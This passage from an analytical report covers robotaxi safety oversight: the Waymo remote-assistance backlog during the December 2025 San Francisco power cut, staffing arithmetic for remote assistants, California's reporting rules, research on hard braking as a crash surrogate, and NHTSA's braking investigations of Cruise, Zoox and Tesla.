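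Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead them. This conclusion deserves some caution because, as Smith (2024) points out, the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators.

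The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused driverless service elsewhere that week. Cruise then recalled 950 automated driving systems because of the collision software. NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians, separate from its investigation of their hard braking. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also investigated, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human in California, and GM later stopped funding the company, according to the California State Assembly.

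### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. According to Waymo, they coped well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., however, their requests for human confirmation rose well above the usual level, and assistants took longer to reply. Some vehicles waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the vehicles or return them to their depots.

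During those 11 hours, the fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. The vehicle drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. Even if that is right, at least three waiting vehicles obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA's account of a city hearing. The California State Assembly reports that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold.

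Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, notes that staff may then need to free particular vehicles first. This is difficult if the company handles each vehicle's request without considering the other vehicles around it.

Most of the requests were probably unnecessary. Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the company's later changes rely less on people. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives vehicles more context so they send fewer requests. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems right, since a policy of waiting for confirmation that works at one dark junction can fail at hundreds.

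The total of 1,593 doesn't measure how often a vehicle needed help. Waymo told the commission that some of the stops were due to traffic or other drivers, and that without "expert manual review of each individual stoppage event", nobody can be certain in every case that the assistance was necessary. The company had an interest in making the number look less serious, but its argument is sound and applies equally to hard braking, for which California accepts reports that no person has checked.

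### How many assistants a fleet needs

The average number of busy assistants is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the average length of a request in minutes. If 1,000 vehicles each request help every 20 minutes, and each request takes one minute, there are 50 requests a minute and an average of 50 busy assistants. If each vehicle requests help every two minutes instead, the average rises to 500.

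A company needs some spare staff even in normal conditions, because requests don't arrive evenly. With exactly 50 assistants, the queue would keep growing. Having 60 seems to leave a comfortable margin. If requests vary randomly in timing and length, about 12% would wait, for an average of six seconds.

Now suppose the power fails and each of the 1,000 vehicles needs help every two minutes. The 60 assistants can still answer only 60 requests a minute, so each vehicle gets an answer about once every 17 minutes. It spends one of those minutes driving, one being helped and nearly 15 waiting. At any moment, about 880 vehicles are stopped, waiting for help.

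Waymo told a US senator that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each request takes one minute, 70 assistants can keep up only if the average vehicle requests help less than once every 43 minutes. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but no company is likely to employ enough people for a day when the whole fleet needs help at once, so the vehicles need a safe fallback when no one answers.

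### Rules for remote staff

California's April 2026 rules require companies to tell the DMV who their remote assistants are, and to train and certify them. Assistants must be able to immobilize a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency workers. They also need a valid driving licence, but the DMV accepts foreign licences, so they can work abroad. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, and Axios reports that, of the companies the senator questioned, only Waymo uses overseas staff.

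Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, using staff who know what is happening around the vehicle. This rule addresses the 53-minute hold, but the time limit does not apply to requests from the vehicles. Slow answers to those requests kept taxis standing at junctions in December.

The DMV's new reports on immobilized vehicles will leave out most such delays, because they cover only vehicles that a person has to retrieve or drive. If a taxi blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives away after an assistant answers, the company doesn't have to report it. More than 96% of the long stops in December would not be included. The utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally claims confidentiality for its figures and disclosed the December total voluntarily.

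Less information is available at the federal level. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote operations, including how often people intervene. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) reported that all seven refused to disclose how often this happens, and found that staff qualifications and standards for connection delays varied between companies. These findings come from one senator's office rather than a congressional committee, and Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate further. Nobody outside a company can judge whether it has enough remote assistants without knowing how often its vehicles send requests for help.

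Human answers can also be wrong. TechDefused reports that Markey's findings include a case in Austin where a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect input. Vehicles should therefore keep checking for hazards after a person tells them to go.

### When the vehicle should wait

Holding a vehicle makes sense when the expected harm of moving is greater than the expected harm of waiting:

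p H > c t

Waiting for a check is worthwhile when pH > ct, where p is the probability that moving would injure someone, H is the harm of that injury, c is the harm done by each minute of waiting, and t is the expected wait in minutes. Suppose an injury is as bad as blocking a lane for 10,000 minutes. If the chance of injury is 1%, it is worth waiting up to 100 minutes, but if it is one in 100,000, it is worth waiting only six seconds. These figures are invented, but they show why a check that makes sense when human assistants answer in five seconds can become harmful when they take 15 minutes.

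| Situation | Wait for a person? | What to do if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle may have hit a person or an unidentified object | Yes | Stay put and send someone to the scene |
| The sensors have lost track of a person right beside the vehicle | Yes | Stay put and keep trying to reach staff |
| A traffic signal is dark but the junction is clear | Briefly, if the software is unsure | Cross as at a four-way stop |
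| The vehicle is on a railway crossing or blocking an ambulance, with no sign of contact | No | Move to the nearest clear place |
| The vehicle braked hard without contact and the way is now clear | No | Drive on and save the data |

The case for holding the vehicle is clearest after a suspected collision, because moving could do severe harm and the software may be unable to locate the injured person. Checking these cases would require few extra staff. Companies reported 927 automated-vehicle crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly, or between two and three a day nationwide. Software that waited after every suspected contact would also stop for some harmless bumps, but probably not often enough to overwhelm the assistants. Companies should put requests for these checks at the front of the queue.

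The hardest case is a suspected collision in a place where it is dangerous to stop, such as a motorway lane. Another vehicle may hit the stopped vehicle, but moving it may drag someone. Staying put with the hazard lights on is probably the better default, unless the vehicle is on a level crossing and a train is approaching. No simple rule will cover every case, which is a good reason to have a person available within seconds.

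Hard braking alone is a poor reason to keep a vehicle stopped for a human check. If a taxi stops for a plastic bag and touches nothing, the main danger comes from the traffic behind, and making the taxi wait in the lane prolongs that danger. An assistant could confirm that the road is clear, but the taxi's sensors can usually do that sooner. A reviewer can work out later why the taxi braked, provided the company keeps the recording.

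## How well sudden braking predicts crashes

A fleet's crash record takes a long time to become informative. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police per million miles. At that rate, a company would expect 0.06 such crashes in the 50,000 test miles that California requires. Hard stops are far more common, so a regulator could judge a fleet much sooner if they reliably predicted crash risk. Researchers have studied whether they do so for decades, mostly with human drivers.

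### When a common event can stand in for a rare one

A surrogate is a common event that researchers use in place of crashes. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) sets two conditions for a good surrogate. It must have the same or similar causes as a crash, and it must become more frequent in the same circumstances as crashes. Ideally, the ratio of surrogates to crashes also stays constant, so that comparisons based on surrogates give the same results as comparisons based on crashes.

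Suppose tired and alert drivers cover the same distance. If the tired drivers have 20 crashes and 200 near-crashes, and the alert drivers have 10 and 100, either count shows that tiredness doubles the risk. But tired drivers may also fail to react, so more of their close calls end in a collision. If they have 20 crashes and only 100 near-crashes, they still crash twice as often, but the near-crash count alone suggests that tiredness makes no difference. The combined count (120 against 110) suggests that it raises the risk by only 9%.

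Hard braking is especially prone to this problem because it is a response to danger as well as a sign of it. For example, a driver who never braked for hazards would crash often without recording any hard stops.

### Drivers who have more near-crashes

The best-known test of near-crashes uses data from *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006). Researchers fitted cameras and sensors to 100 people's cars and recorded their everyday driving for a year. When a measurement crossed a trigger, such as braking at 0.76 g (7.5 m/s²), software saved the video from 60 seconds before to 30 seconds after, and trained staff watched it. They counted any measurable contact as a crash, and counted an event as a near-crash if someone avoided a crash only by a rapid manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. The cameras recorded 69 crashes, and the staff identified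 about 760 near-crashes.

Guo and colleagues found that each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes for that driver. Their model predicts 0.1 crashes during the study for a driver with no near-crashes and 0.8 for a driver with ten. This large difference between drivers could help an insurer find customers who are likely to crash, but it doesn't show which of a driver's near-crashes was the most dangerous.

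The evidence for a constant ratio between crashes and near-crashes is mixed. Guo and colleagues found no significant variation with the driver's age or sex, the lighting or the weather, but the ratio did vary with traffic density, road alignment and surface condition. With only 69 crashes, the study could easily have missed other variation. Combining near-crashes with crashes always gave lower but more precise estimates of how dangerous each risk factor was than using crashes alone. A factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is therefore probably at least as dangerous as it looks.

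Hard braking is less useful for identifying individual crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only five of the 14 crashes. This is partly a matter of definition, since an event counts as a near-crash only if someone avoids the collision. Still, a search for hard braking before the impact would have missed at least nine of the 14 crashes. The crashes also had more contributing factors than the near-crashes, 2.9 on average against 2.3, which Seacrist (2020) gives as a reason for caution.

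Guo and colleagues did not consider the missing reactions a problem, because they wanted to measure risk factors such as drowsiness and did not count the driver's reaction as one. That is reasonable for their purpose but much less so for an automated vehicle, because the software's reaction is a large part of what a regulator wants to assess.

A much larger study, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), later recorded more than 3,000 drivers at six US sites. During its planning, Guo and colleagues expected a study with a few thousand participants to record about 1,000 crashes, which is a small number once researchers divide them by type and cause.

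Later work supports using near-crashes as surrogates for crashes, within limits. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, from Virginia Tech, combines human ratings of severity with machine-learning models and concludes that near-crashes are useful in safety models specifically for events of high and moderate severity. Many stops that only cross a braking threshold would be milder than that. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* drops the assumption of a constant ratio between near-crashes and crashes, and estimates the ratio from the circumstances of each event. The predicted number of crashes was reasonably close to the actual number, but the test used only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

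### Roads where people brake hard

Recent research has used hard braking to find dangerous places rather than dangerous drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, compared ten years of police-reported crashes with hard braking by cars connected to Android Auto, Google's in-car software, on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did, which is the main reason a road authority might use it to act before people get hurt.

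Segments with more hard braking per mile had higher crash rates, even after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps, lanes and bends, but the link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. Their model relates the crash rate to the logarithm of the braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate corresponds to a crash rate 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California. Both coefficients are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with this many segments.

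Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a junction between two San Francisco Bay Area freeways, where traffic joins and leaves within about 100 metres. The junction had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for California's freeways. Under the California coefficient, however, a 70-fold difference in braking would raise the crash rate by only about 9%. The presence of a ramp has a far larger effect in the model.

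The study's braking and crash data also cover different periods, since the braking data came from a single recent month. The study can therefore only capture features of a road that change slowly, such as its layout. It also used a low threshold for hard braking, which The Tech Outlook's *Google Research presents a new research establishing Hard-braking events (HBEs) as indicators* puts at 3 m/s², well below California's 5 m/s² for automated vehicles. In their summary, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li suggest using hard braking as a leading measure of road safety. The evidence supports using it to choose which roads to inspect, at least in Virginia.

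Where a vehicle brakes hard can matter as much as how often. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. Hard braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line was strongly associated with crashes. A driver who brakes hard that far back has probably met an unexpected queue, while one who does so near the line may be stopping for a red light. Eight junctions is a small sample, but a regulator could use distance from the stop line to separate routine stops from unusual ones.

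Engineers also use hard braking to judge changes to a road. *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) reports that hard braking fell by 14% at a junction in Indiana after engineers added a protected left-turn signal. This suggests an improvement, although the count alone doesn't show that crashes fell too.

### Estimating collisions from near misses

Extreme value analysis is a more direct way to estimate crash risk from near misses. An analyst measures how close each encounter came to a collision, fits a curve to the closest ones and extends the curve to the point of contact. The smallest time to collision in each encounter is a suitable measure. Braking force doesn't work as well because no particular deceleration corresponds to a crash.

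One common version keeps only the encounters whose margin fell below a threshold, u. The chance that such an encounter ends in a collision is then:

P = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how quickly encounters become rarer as the margin shrinks, and the shape ξ describes whether that decline speeds up or slows down. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes P = e^(−u/σ). When ξ is negative and u is at least σ/|ξ|, the curve ends before the margin reaches zero, so the estimated chance of a collision is zero.

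Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters with a margin under one second, and the scale is 0.15 seconds. The table shows how much the answer depends on the shape.

| Shape, ξ | Encounters with a margin under 0.5 s | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 17 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 36 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 6.0 |

With 1,000 encounters, an analyst could probably distinguish 17 very close ones from 56. With 100 encounters, the expected numbers would be about two, four and six, and chance could easily hide the difference, even though the collision estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 350. The method therefore needs many near misses, and an honest analyst will report a wide range.

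Automated vehicles are good at collecting this kind of data because their sensors track what is around them. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues used such data to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) extends the approach to whole corridors. The automated vehicles serve mainly as moving sensors, so these estimates concern the roads and don't establish how safely the vehicles drive.

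A fleet operator could apply the method to its own near misses, but not to California's braking reports alone, because they don't give the smallest margin the vehicle reached. The method assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss, but a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit her without having had a similar near miss before.

### Whether the evidence applies to automated vehicles

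Automated vehicles react faster than people, so they may not have to brake as hard for the same hazard. Suppose something blocks the road 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 17.5 metres left and must brake at 6.4 m/s², which is above California's threshold. An automated vehicle that reacts in 0.2 seconds has 37 metres left and can stop by braking at 3 m/s², which is below the threshold.

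So when an automated vehicle brakes hard, slow reactions are a less likely explanation than they would be for a person. The hazard may have appeared very late, the software may have predicted it badly, or there may have been no hazard. Human drivers also differ in how attentive they are, which helps to explain why those with more near-crashes crash more often. Vehicles that run the same software don't differ in this way, so differences in their hard braking are more likely to reflect where they drive.

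*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that near misses and harsh braking, along with collisions, are among the most useful evidence about Tesla's supervised system. This is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it, and a supervised system also has a human who can intervene. The only public comparison of an automated fleet's hard stops with its own crashes seems to be the totals in federal regulators' investigation of Cruise. Researchers have studied the crashes in more detail, especially those in which another vehicle hits the automated one from behind.

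#### Rear-end crashes in automated fleets

Rear-end crashes make up a large share of automated vehicles' crashes. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) groups crashes with similar features and finds a rear-end pattern among Level 4 vehicles, with the damage to the other vehicle mostly at its front. Unnecessary braking could explain the large share, but so could automation preventing other types of crash more effectively. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 30 of them someone hits their car from behind. If automation cuts those 30 by 40% and all the others by 80%, 32 crashes remain, and the car is hit from behind in 18 of them, or 56%.

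Crash rates avoid this problem. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety calculated them for Waymo, using crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. They judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, then compared the rate of those crashes over about 50 million driverless miles with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

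| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Waymo hit a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |

Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's vehicles 40% less often than into human-driven ones, but the interval for the ratio just includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. The result is good evidence that Waymo's braking doesn't make these crashes much more common than they are for human drivers. Unnecessary braking may still have caused some of the 13 crashes, and the result applies only to Waymo.

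Teoh and colleagues' sample for all companies, with and without drivers aboard, includes 53 front-to-rear crashes that were possibly serious enough to report. The automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in only three of them, but the researchers thought it was, or might have been, the main contributor in seven. In at least four of those seven, it did not strike the other vehicle, and abrupt braking is one possible explanation for how it contributed.

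*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes every company that reports driverless crashes, not just those that publish their mileage. Without mileage, Jang could not calculate crash rates, so he compared how often automated vehicles hit others from behind with how often others hit them from behind. Among crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the ratio was 0.12, or about one crash of the first kind for every eight of the second. For human drivers the ratio is 1. Excluding the largest operator, the ratio for automated vehicles was 0.14, though with an interval from 0 to 0.45.

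A low ratio could mean that automated vehicles rarely hit others, or that others often hit them. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could lower the ratio by leading others to hit automated vehicles more often. He sees no sign of this, because automated vehicles hit from behind were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). This is only weakly reassuring, because a car that brakes for nothing may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, as in the motorway example, or may have just stopped, like the taxi that braked for the plastic bag. The rates from Teoh and colleagues are more informative, and suggest that Waymo's ratio is low mainly because its vehicles rarely hit anyone.

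### Ranking fleets

A regulator could rank fleets by hard braking only if the ratio of hard stops to crashes were roughly the same for all of them. Nobody has shown this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Companies choose different braking thresholds, and the link between braking and crashes differed greatly even between human drivers in two states.

Differences in routes could reverse a ranking of companies by hard braking. In the California data from Li and colleagues, hard braking was about ten times as frequent per mile on local roads as on controlled-access highways, but the average crash rate was only 1.5 times as high. A company that tests mainly on local streets would look about ten times worse than one that tests on freeways. Tesla's fear that braking reports could misrepresent its vehicles is justified if regulators or journalists use the counts to rank companies. Comparing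 fleets on the same type of road still wouldn't remove the effect of their different thresholds for hard braking.

### Tracking one fleet across software versions

Comparing two versions within the same fleet removes some of these problems, because the vehicles, routes and recording methods can stay the same. Hard stops are also common enough to detect a change quickly. Detecting a 20% improvement takes roughly 180 events under the old version and 144 under the new one. At one hard stop per 1,000 miles, that takes 180,000 miles per version, which the earlier fleet of 1,000 taxis would drive in a day. At Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, the same comparison using crashes would take 141 million miles, or nearly two years, per version.

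A company should count hard stops for more than a day, to cover different weather and traffic. The harder problem is that a new version may change when the vehicle brakes. If the company has raised the software's threshold for braking hard, a lower count could mean that the software has become more dangerous. The count is most useful as a warning. If hard stops double after an update, someone should find out what changed.

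Low-speed collisions are a better measure of progress than sudden braking, because a collision is a bad outcome whatever the braking policy. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company used the rates of its least severe events to track longer-term improvement. Its 6.1 million miles with trained drivers aboard were enough to detect moderate to large differences in those rates, but not in the rates of rarer, more serious crashes.

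### Choosing events to examine

Hard stops can help select events for a person to examine even if the ratio of hard stops to crashes varies or is unknown. Reviewing them only has to reveal faults more often than reviewing the same amount of randomly chosen driving. The 100-Car study used braking in this way, as a trigger for people to watch the video, and did not treat every trigger as a near-crash.

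Evidence from human drivers suggests that the smallest margin the vehicle reached is probably a better guide to danger than how hard it braked, and that braking in an unusual place deserves more attention than braking at a stop line. For false braking, the relevant margin is usually the one to the car behind. A company should also flag encounters in which the margin became very small and its vehicle did not brake. In the 100-Car study, the driver made no attempt to avoid the collision in about a third of the crashes.

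## What investigations of sudden braking have found

Choosing hard stops for review is worthwhile only if reviewers find faults that engineers can fix. The best public evidence on whether they do comes from NHTSA's investigations of sudden braking by Cruise and Zoox robotaxis and by ordinary cars from Tesla and Honda.

NHTSA begins with a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to a more detailed engineering analysis. Either can end in a recall. A recall for a software fault may not require any vehicle to go to a garage. The company files a report on the defect and its remedy, and the remedy may be a software update that it installed months earlier.

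| Vehicles | Number | Opened | What prompted the case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis | 1,194 | December 2022 | Three crash reports | Closed in August 2024 after a recall |
| Zoox robotaxis | 258 | May 2024 | Two crashes | Closed in March 2025 after a recall |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | February 2022 | 314 complaints | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Almost 3 million | February 2022 | 278 complaints | Upgraded in April 2024; outcome unclear |
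| Honda Insight and Passport | About 295,000 | March 2024 | Complaints | Upgraded in January 2025; outcome unclear |

### The Cruise investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise, PE22-014, on 12 December 2022. Its opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2022), cites three crash reports. In each crash, another road user approached quickly from behind, the Cruise vehicle braked hard in response, and the road user hit the back of it. Each Cruise vehicle had a safety driver aboard. Two people were hurt, including a cyclist, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM’s Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues*.

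The same case covered Cruise vehicles that had become stuck in traffic with nobody aboard to move them. NHTSA had heard about these incidents from Cruise, the press and San Francisco's transport agencies, but did not know how many there had been. Its information on hard braking was also incomplete, because the federal reporting rules didn't cover hard stops and the agency learned of one only when someone hit the car.

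Over the next eleven months, Cruise gave the agency documents and videos. NHTSA also collected information from five other operators of automated vehicles, though its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), doesn't compare them with Cruise. The summary reports 7,632 hard-braking events commanded by Cruise's software. Events were counted if they met thresholds such as a rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". Most were identified by these measurements rather than by complaints, though ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* calls them "reports of hard braking".

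Investigators concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. The ten include the three that prompted the investigation, and two of the other seven have lower report numbers than some of those three. If the numbers follow the order of filing, NHTSA already had both reports in December 2022 but didn't connect them with hard braking until later.

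#### Three causes of the same symptom

Cruise filed a recall, 24E-067, on 9 August 2024. It covered all 1,194 vehicles in the company's US fleet and named three ways in which the software could brake unexpectedly when someone was close behind:

- It could wrongly predict where the road user behind was about to go.
- Its sensors could become less precise because that road user was so close.
- It could react to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the road user behind.

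The first two faults are strange because braking is usually the worst response when someone is about to hit the vehicle from behind. It makes sense only if the software predicts that the person will end up in front. A cyclist coming up fast behind a taxi might pull out and cut across its path. If the taxi wrongly predicts this, it will brake just as the cyclist reaches its rear bumper.

The third fault is ordinary false braking that happens at a bad moment. Engineers would look for its cause in how the software interprets the road ahead, whereas the first fault lies in how the software predicts the movements of people behind. All three can produce the same speed trace. Telling them apart requires knowing what object the software had detected, where the object was and where the software expected it to go.

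California's new reporting form would not be enough to show whether braking was justified. Companies must report what type of object triggered the braking, but not whether it was ahead of or behind the vehicle. A company would report a stop caused by a wrong prediction about a cyclist as a stop for a cyclist, which would look like good driving.

Cruise says it reduced the problem through changes to perception, prediction and planning. It released some of these changes during 2023 and others while its fleet was off the road, between October 2023 and May 2024. The recall therefore described repairs Cruise had already made. NHTSA closed the case on 20 August 2024, citing the recall and data from Cruise that showed less hard braking after the updates. The agency had found no crashes or injuries from the immobilized vehicles.

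How well the repairs would have worked in a large driverless fleet is unknown, because Cruise had resumed driving only with people aboard.

#### Cruise's side

Cruise disputed that it had a defect to recall. At a meeting in February 2024, it presented data to NHTSA indicating that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. In July the agency asked it to file a recall so that the case could be closed. Cruise agreed on 5 August "in the interest of resolving" the matter, but said it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. It identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to the fault; NHTSA had identified ten.

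The comparison with human drivers may be correct, but it is hard to make fairly. Data on human driving can show how often people brake hard, but they less easily show how often the braking was unexpected, because that requires judging each event. NHTSA's closing summary doesn't give Cruise's figures or explain how the company judged which braking was unexpected.

Even if Cruise's rate was low, NHTSA was right to want the fault fixed, because it had three identifiable causes and Cruise could correct them all with software.

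The counts of eight and ten collisions may differ because Cruise and NHTSA used different definitions. Cruise counted collisions that might be related to one fault, while NHTSA counted crashes to which the vehicles had contributed. Still, the two counts show that organizations with access to much the same evidence can disagree about which crashes to count as part of a braking problem.

#### One crash per 763 hard stops

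Ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events is about one crash for every 763 events. If Cruise's count of eight crashes is right, the rate is one per 954. Chance adds further uncertainty, because a fleet that has ten crashes might have a long-run average of anything from about five to 18 over the same driving. That range corresponds to rates from one crash per 1,600 events to one per 415.

A more serious limitation is that the 7,632 events include both necessary and unnecessary braking. If nine in ten were correct responses to real hazards, and all ten crashes followed the other 763 events, there would be one crash per 76 false stops. If half the events were false stops, and all ten crashes still followed those, there would be one per 382. NHTSA didn't publish a breakdown of correct and false stops, so the overall ratio of crashes to events doesn't show how dangerous unnecessary braking is.

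The ratio also depends on the threshold, which NHTSA did not publish. A lower threshold would have added many gentle stops, making the same ten crashes look rarer. Software improvements can also distort the ratio. An update that prevented 4,000 harmless stops but no crashes would change it to one crash per 363 events, making the fleet appear twice as dangerous even though it had become no worse.

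The crashes may not all be among the 7,632 events. NHTSA lists 7,626 incidents from Cruise and ten from crash reports, for a total of 7,632 after removing duplicates. That implies only four duplicates, so six of the ten crashes seem to be missing from Cruise's list. But another row of the same table lists Cruise as having reported all ten crashes, and NHTSA doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The total is more useful for estimating how long a review would take. Examining all 7,632 events at 15 minutes each would take 1,908 hours, or about a year for one person. Cruise could easily have afforded to pay someone to do this while it was operating. NHTSA has not said how many of the events a person looked at.

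### Zoox's two faults

NHTSA opened its Zoox case on 10 May 2024, after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025). The agency again asked about hard-braking events that crossed certain thresholds. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), doesn't state how many there were, so nobody can calculate a ratio to compare with Cruise's.

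The analysis linked Zoox's vehicles to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users. Three caused injuries, and Zoox had reported them under the federal order. The fourth was not reportable, so NHTSA could not have learned of it from Zoox's crash reports. This is the clearest example in these cases of braking data revealing something that crash reports had missed, although it revealed another collision rather than a new kind of fault.

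Zoox's March 2025 recall described two situations. In one, the traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near the crosswalk beside the vehicle. The software could respond to the cyclist by braking harder than necessary, which is risky at that moment because the drivers behind have also just started to move and are still close. In the other, which involved a motorcyclist, the software could wrongly predict a collision, as it did in the San Francisco crash of April 2024.

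A map of hard stops might have hinted at the first fault, since the stops would cluster at junctions with traffic lights. But vehicles have many good reasons to brake at junctions. To identify the fault, someone would have to review the recording of the scene and notice that the light had just changed and that the cyclist posed no threat. The braking figures don't include those details.

Zoox had updated every affected vehicle by 7 November 2024, six months after the case opened and four months before the recall. NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025, partly because Zoox's data showed that the update had resolved the problem.

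That data shows only that one kind of error became rarer. Until April 2025, Zoox's software also had the opposite fault of being overconfident about cars creeping out of driveways. Nothing suggests that the braking update caused that fault, but a count of hard stops would not have revealed it.

### Tesla's complaints without crashes

In the Tesla case, drivers were the first to review the braking. Owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars began to complain in November 2021 about sudden slowing for no reason while the cars were controlling their own speed. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened the case. It eventually counted 25,900 reports from all sources after removing duplicates, or about one for every 27 cars, and identified no collisions.

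The complaints concern Tesla's cruise control and its more advanced driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not automatic emergency braking, which runs separately and warns the driver when it intervenes. Most owners described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speeds, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Owners usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

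Much of this braking was fairly gentle. Losing 10 mph in one second is an average deceleration of 4.5 m/s², and losing 20 mph in three seconds is 3 m/s². Both are below the 5 m/s² threshold that California now uses for automated vehicles, though losing 20 mph in one second (8.9 m/s²) is well above it. A search for hard stops using California's threshold might therefore have missed many of the events that alarmed these drivers.

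The limited loss of speed also helps to explain why nobody crashed. In the harshest combination, the car loses 20 mph in one second. If it was travelling at 30 m/s, and a driver one second behind took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink from 30 metres to 16. In the earlier motorway example, the same driver hit the front car because it kept braking until it stopped. With the smaller loss of speed, even a driver half a second behind would have stopped closing in with about a metre to spare.

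NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives only a partial cause. Some patterns in Tesla's data coincided with its mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Aggregate data helped find the cause here because an increase that coincides with a design change gives engineers a specific change to investigate. The data would not explain why a particular shadow made a particular car slow down.

Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, within weeks of the case opening. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints are a poor measure of how much. NHTSA found that complaints tended to arrive when the problem was in the news, and owners may also stop reporting something they have learned to expect.

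The agency closed the case without a recall because it saw little danger to drivers. It added that closing the case did not mean no defect existed. The decision is reasonable for a car with a driver, given 25,900 reports and no known collision. It would be much less reassuring for a robotaxi that slowed in the same way, because it would have no driver to press the accelerator.

### Honda and the missing record

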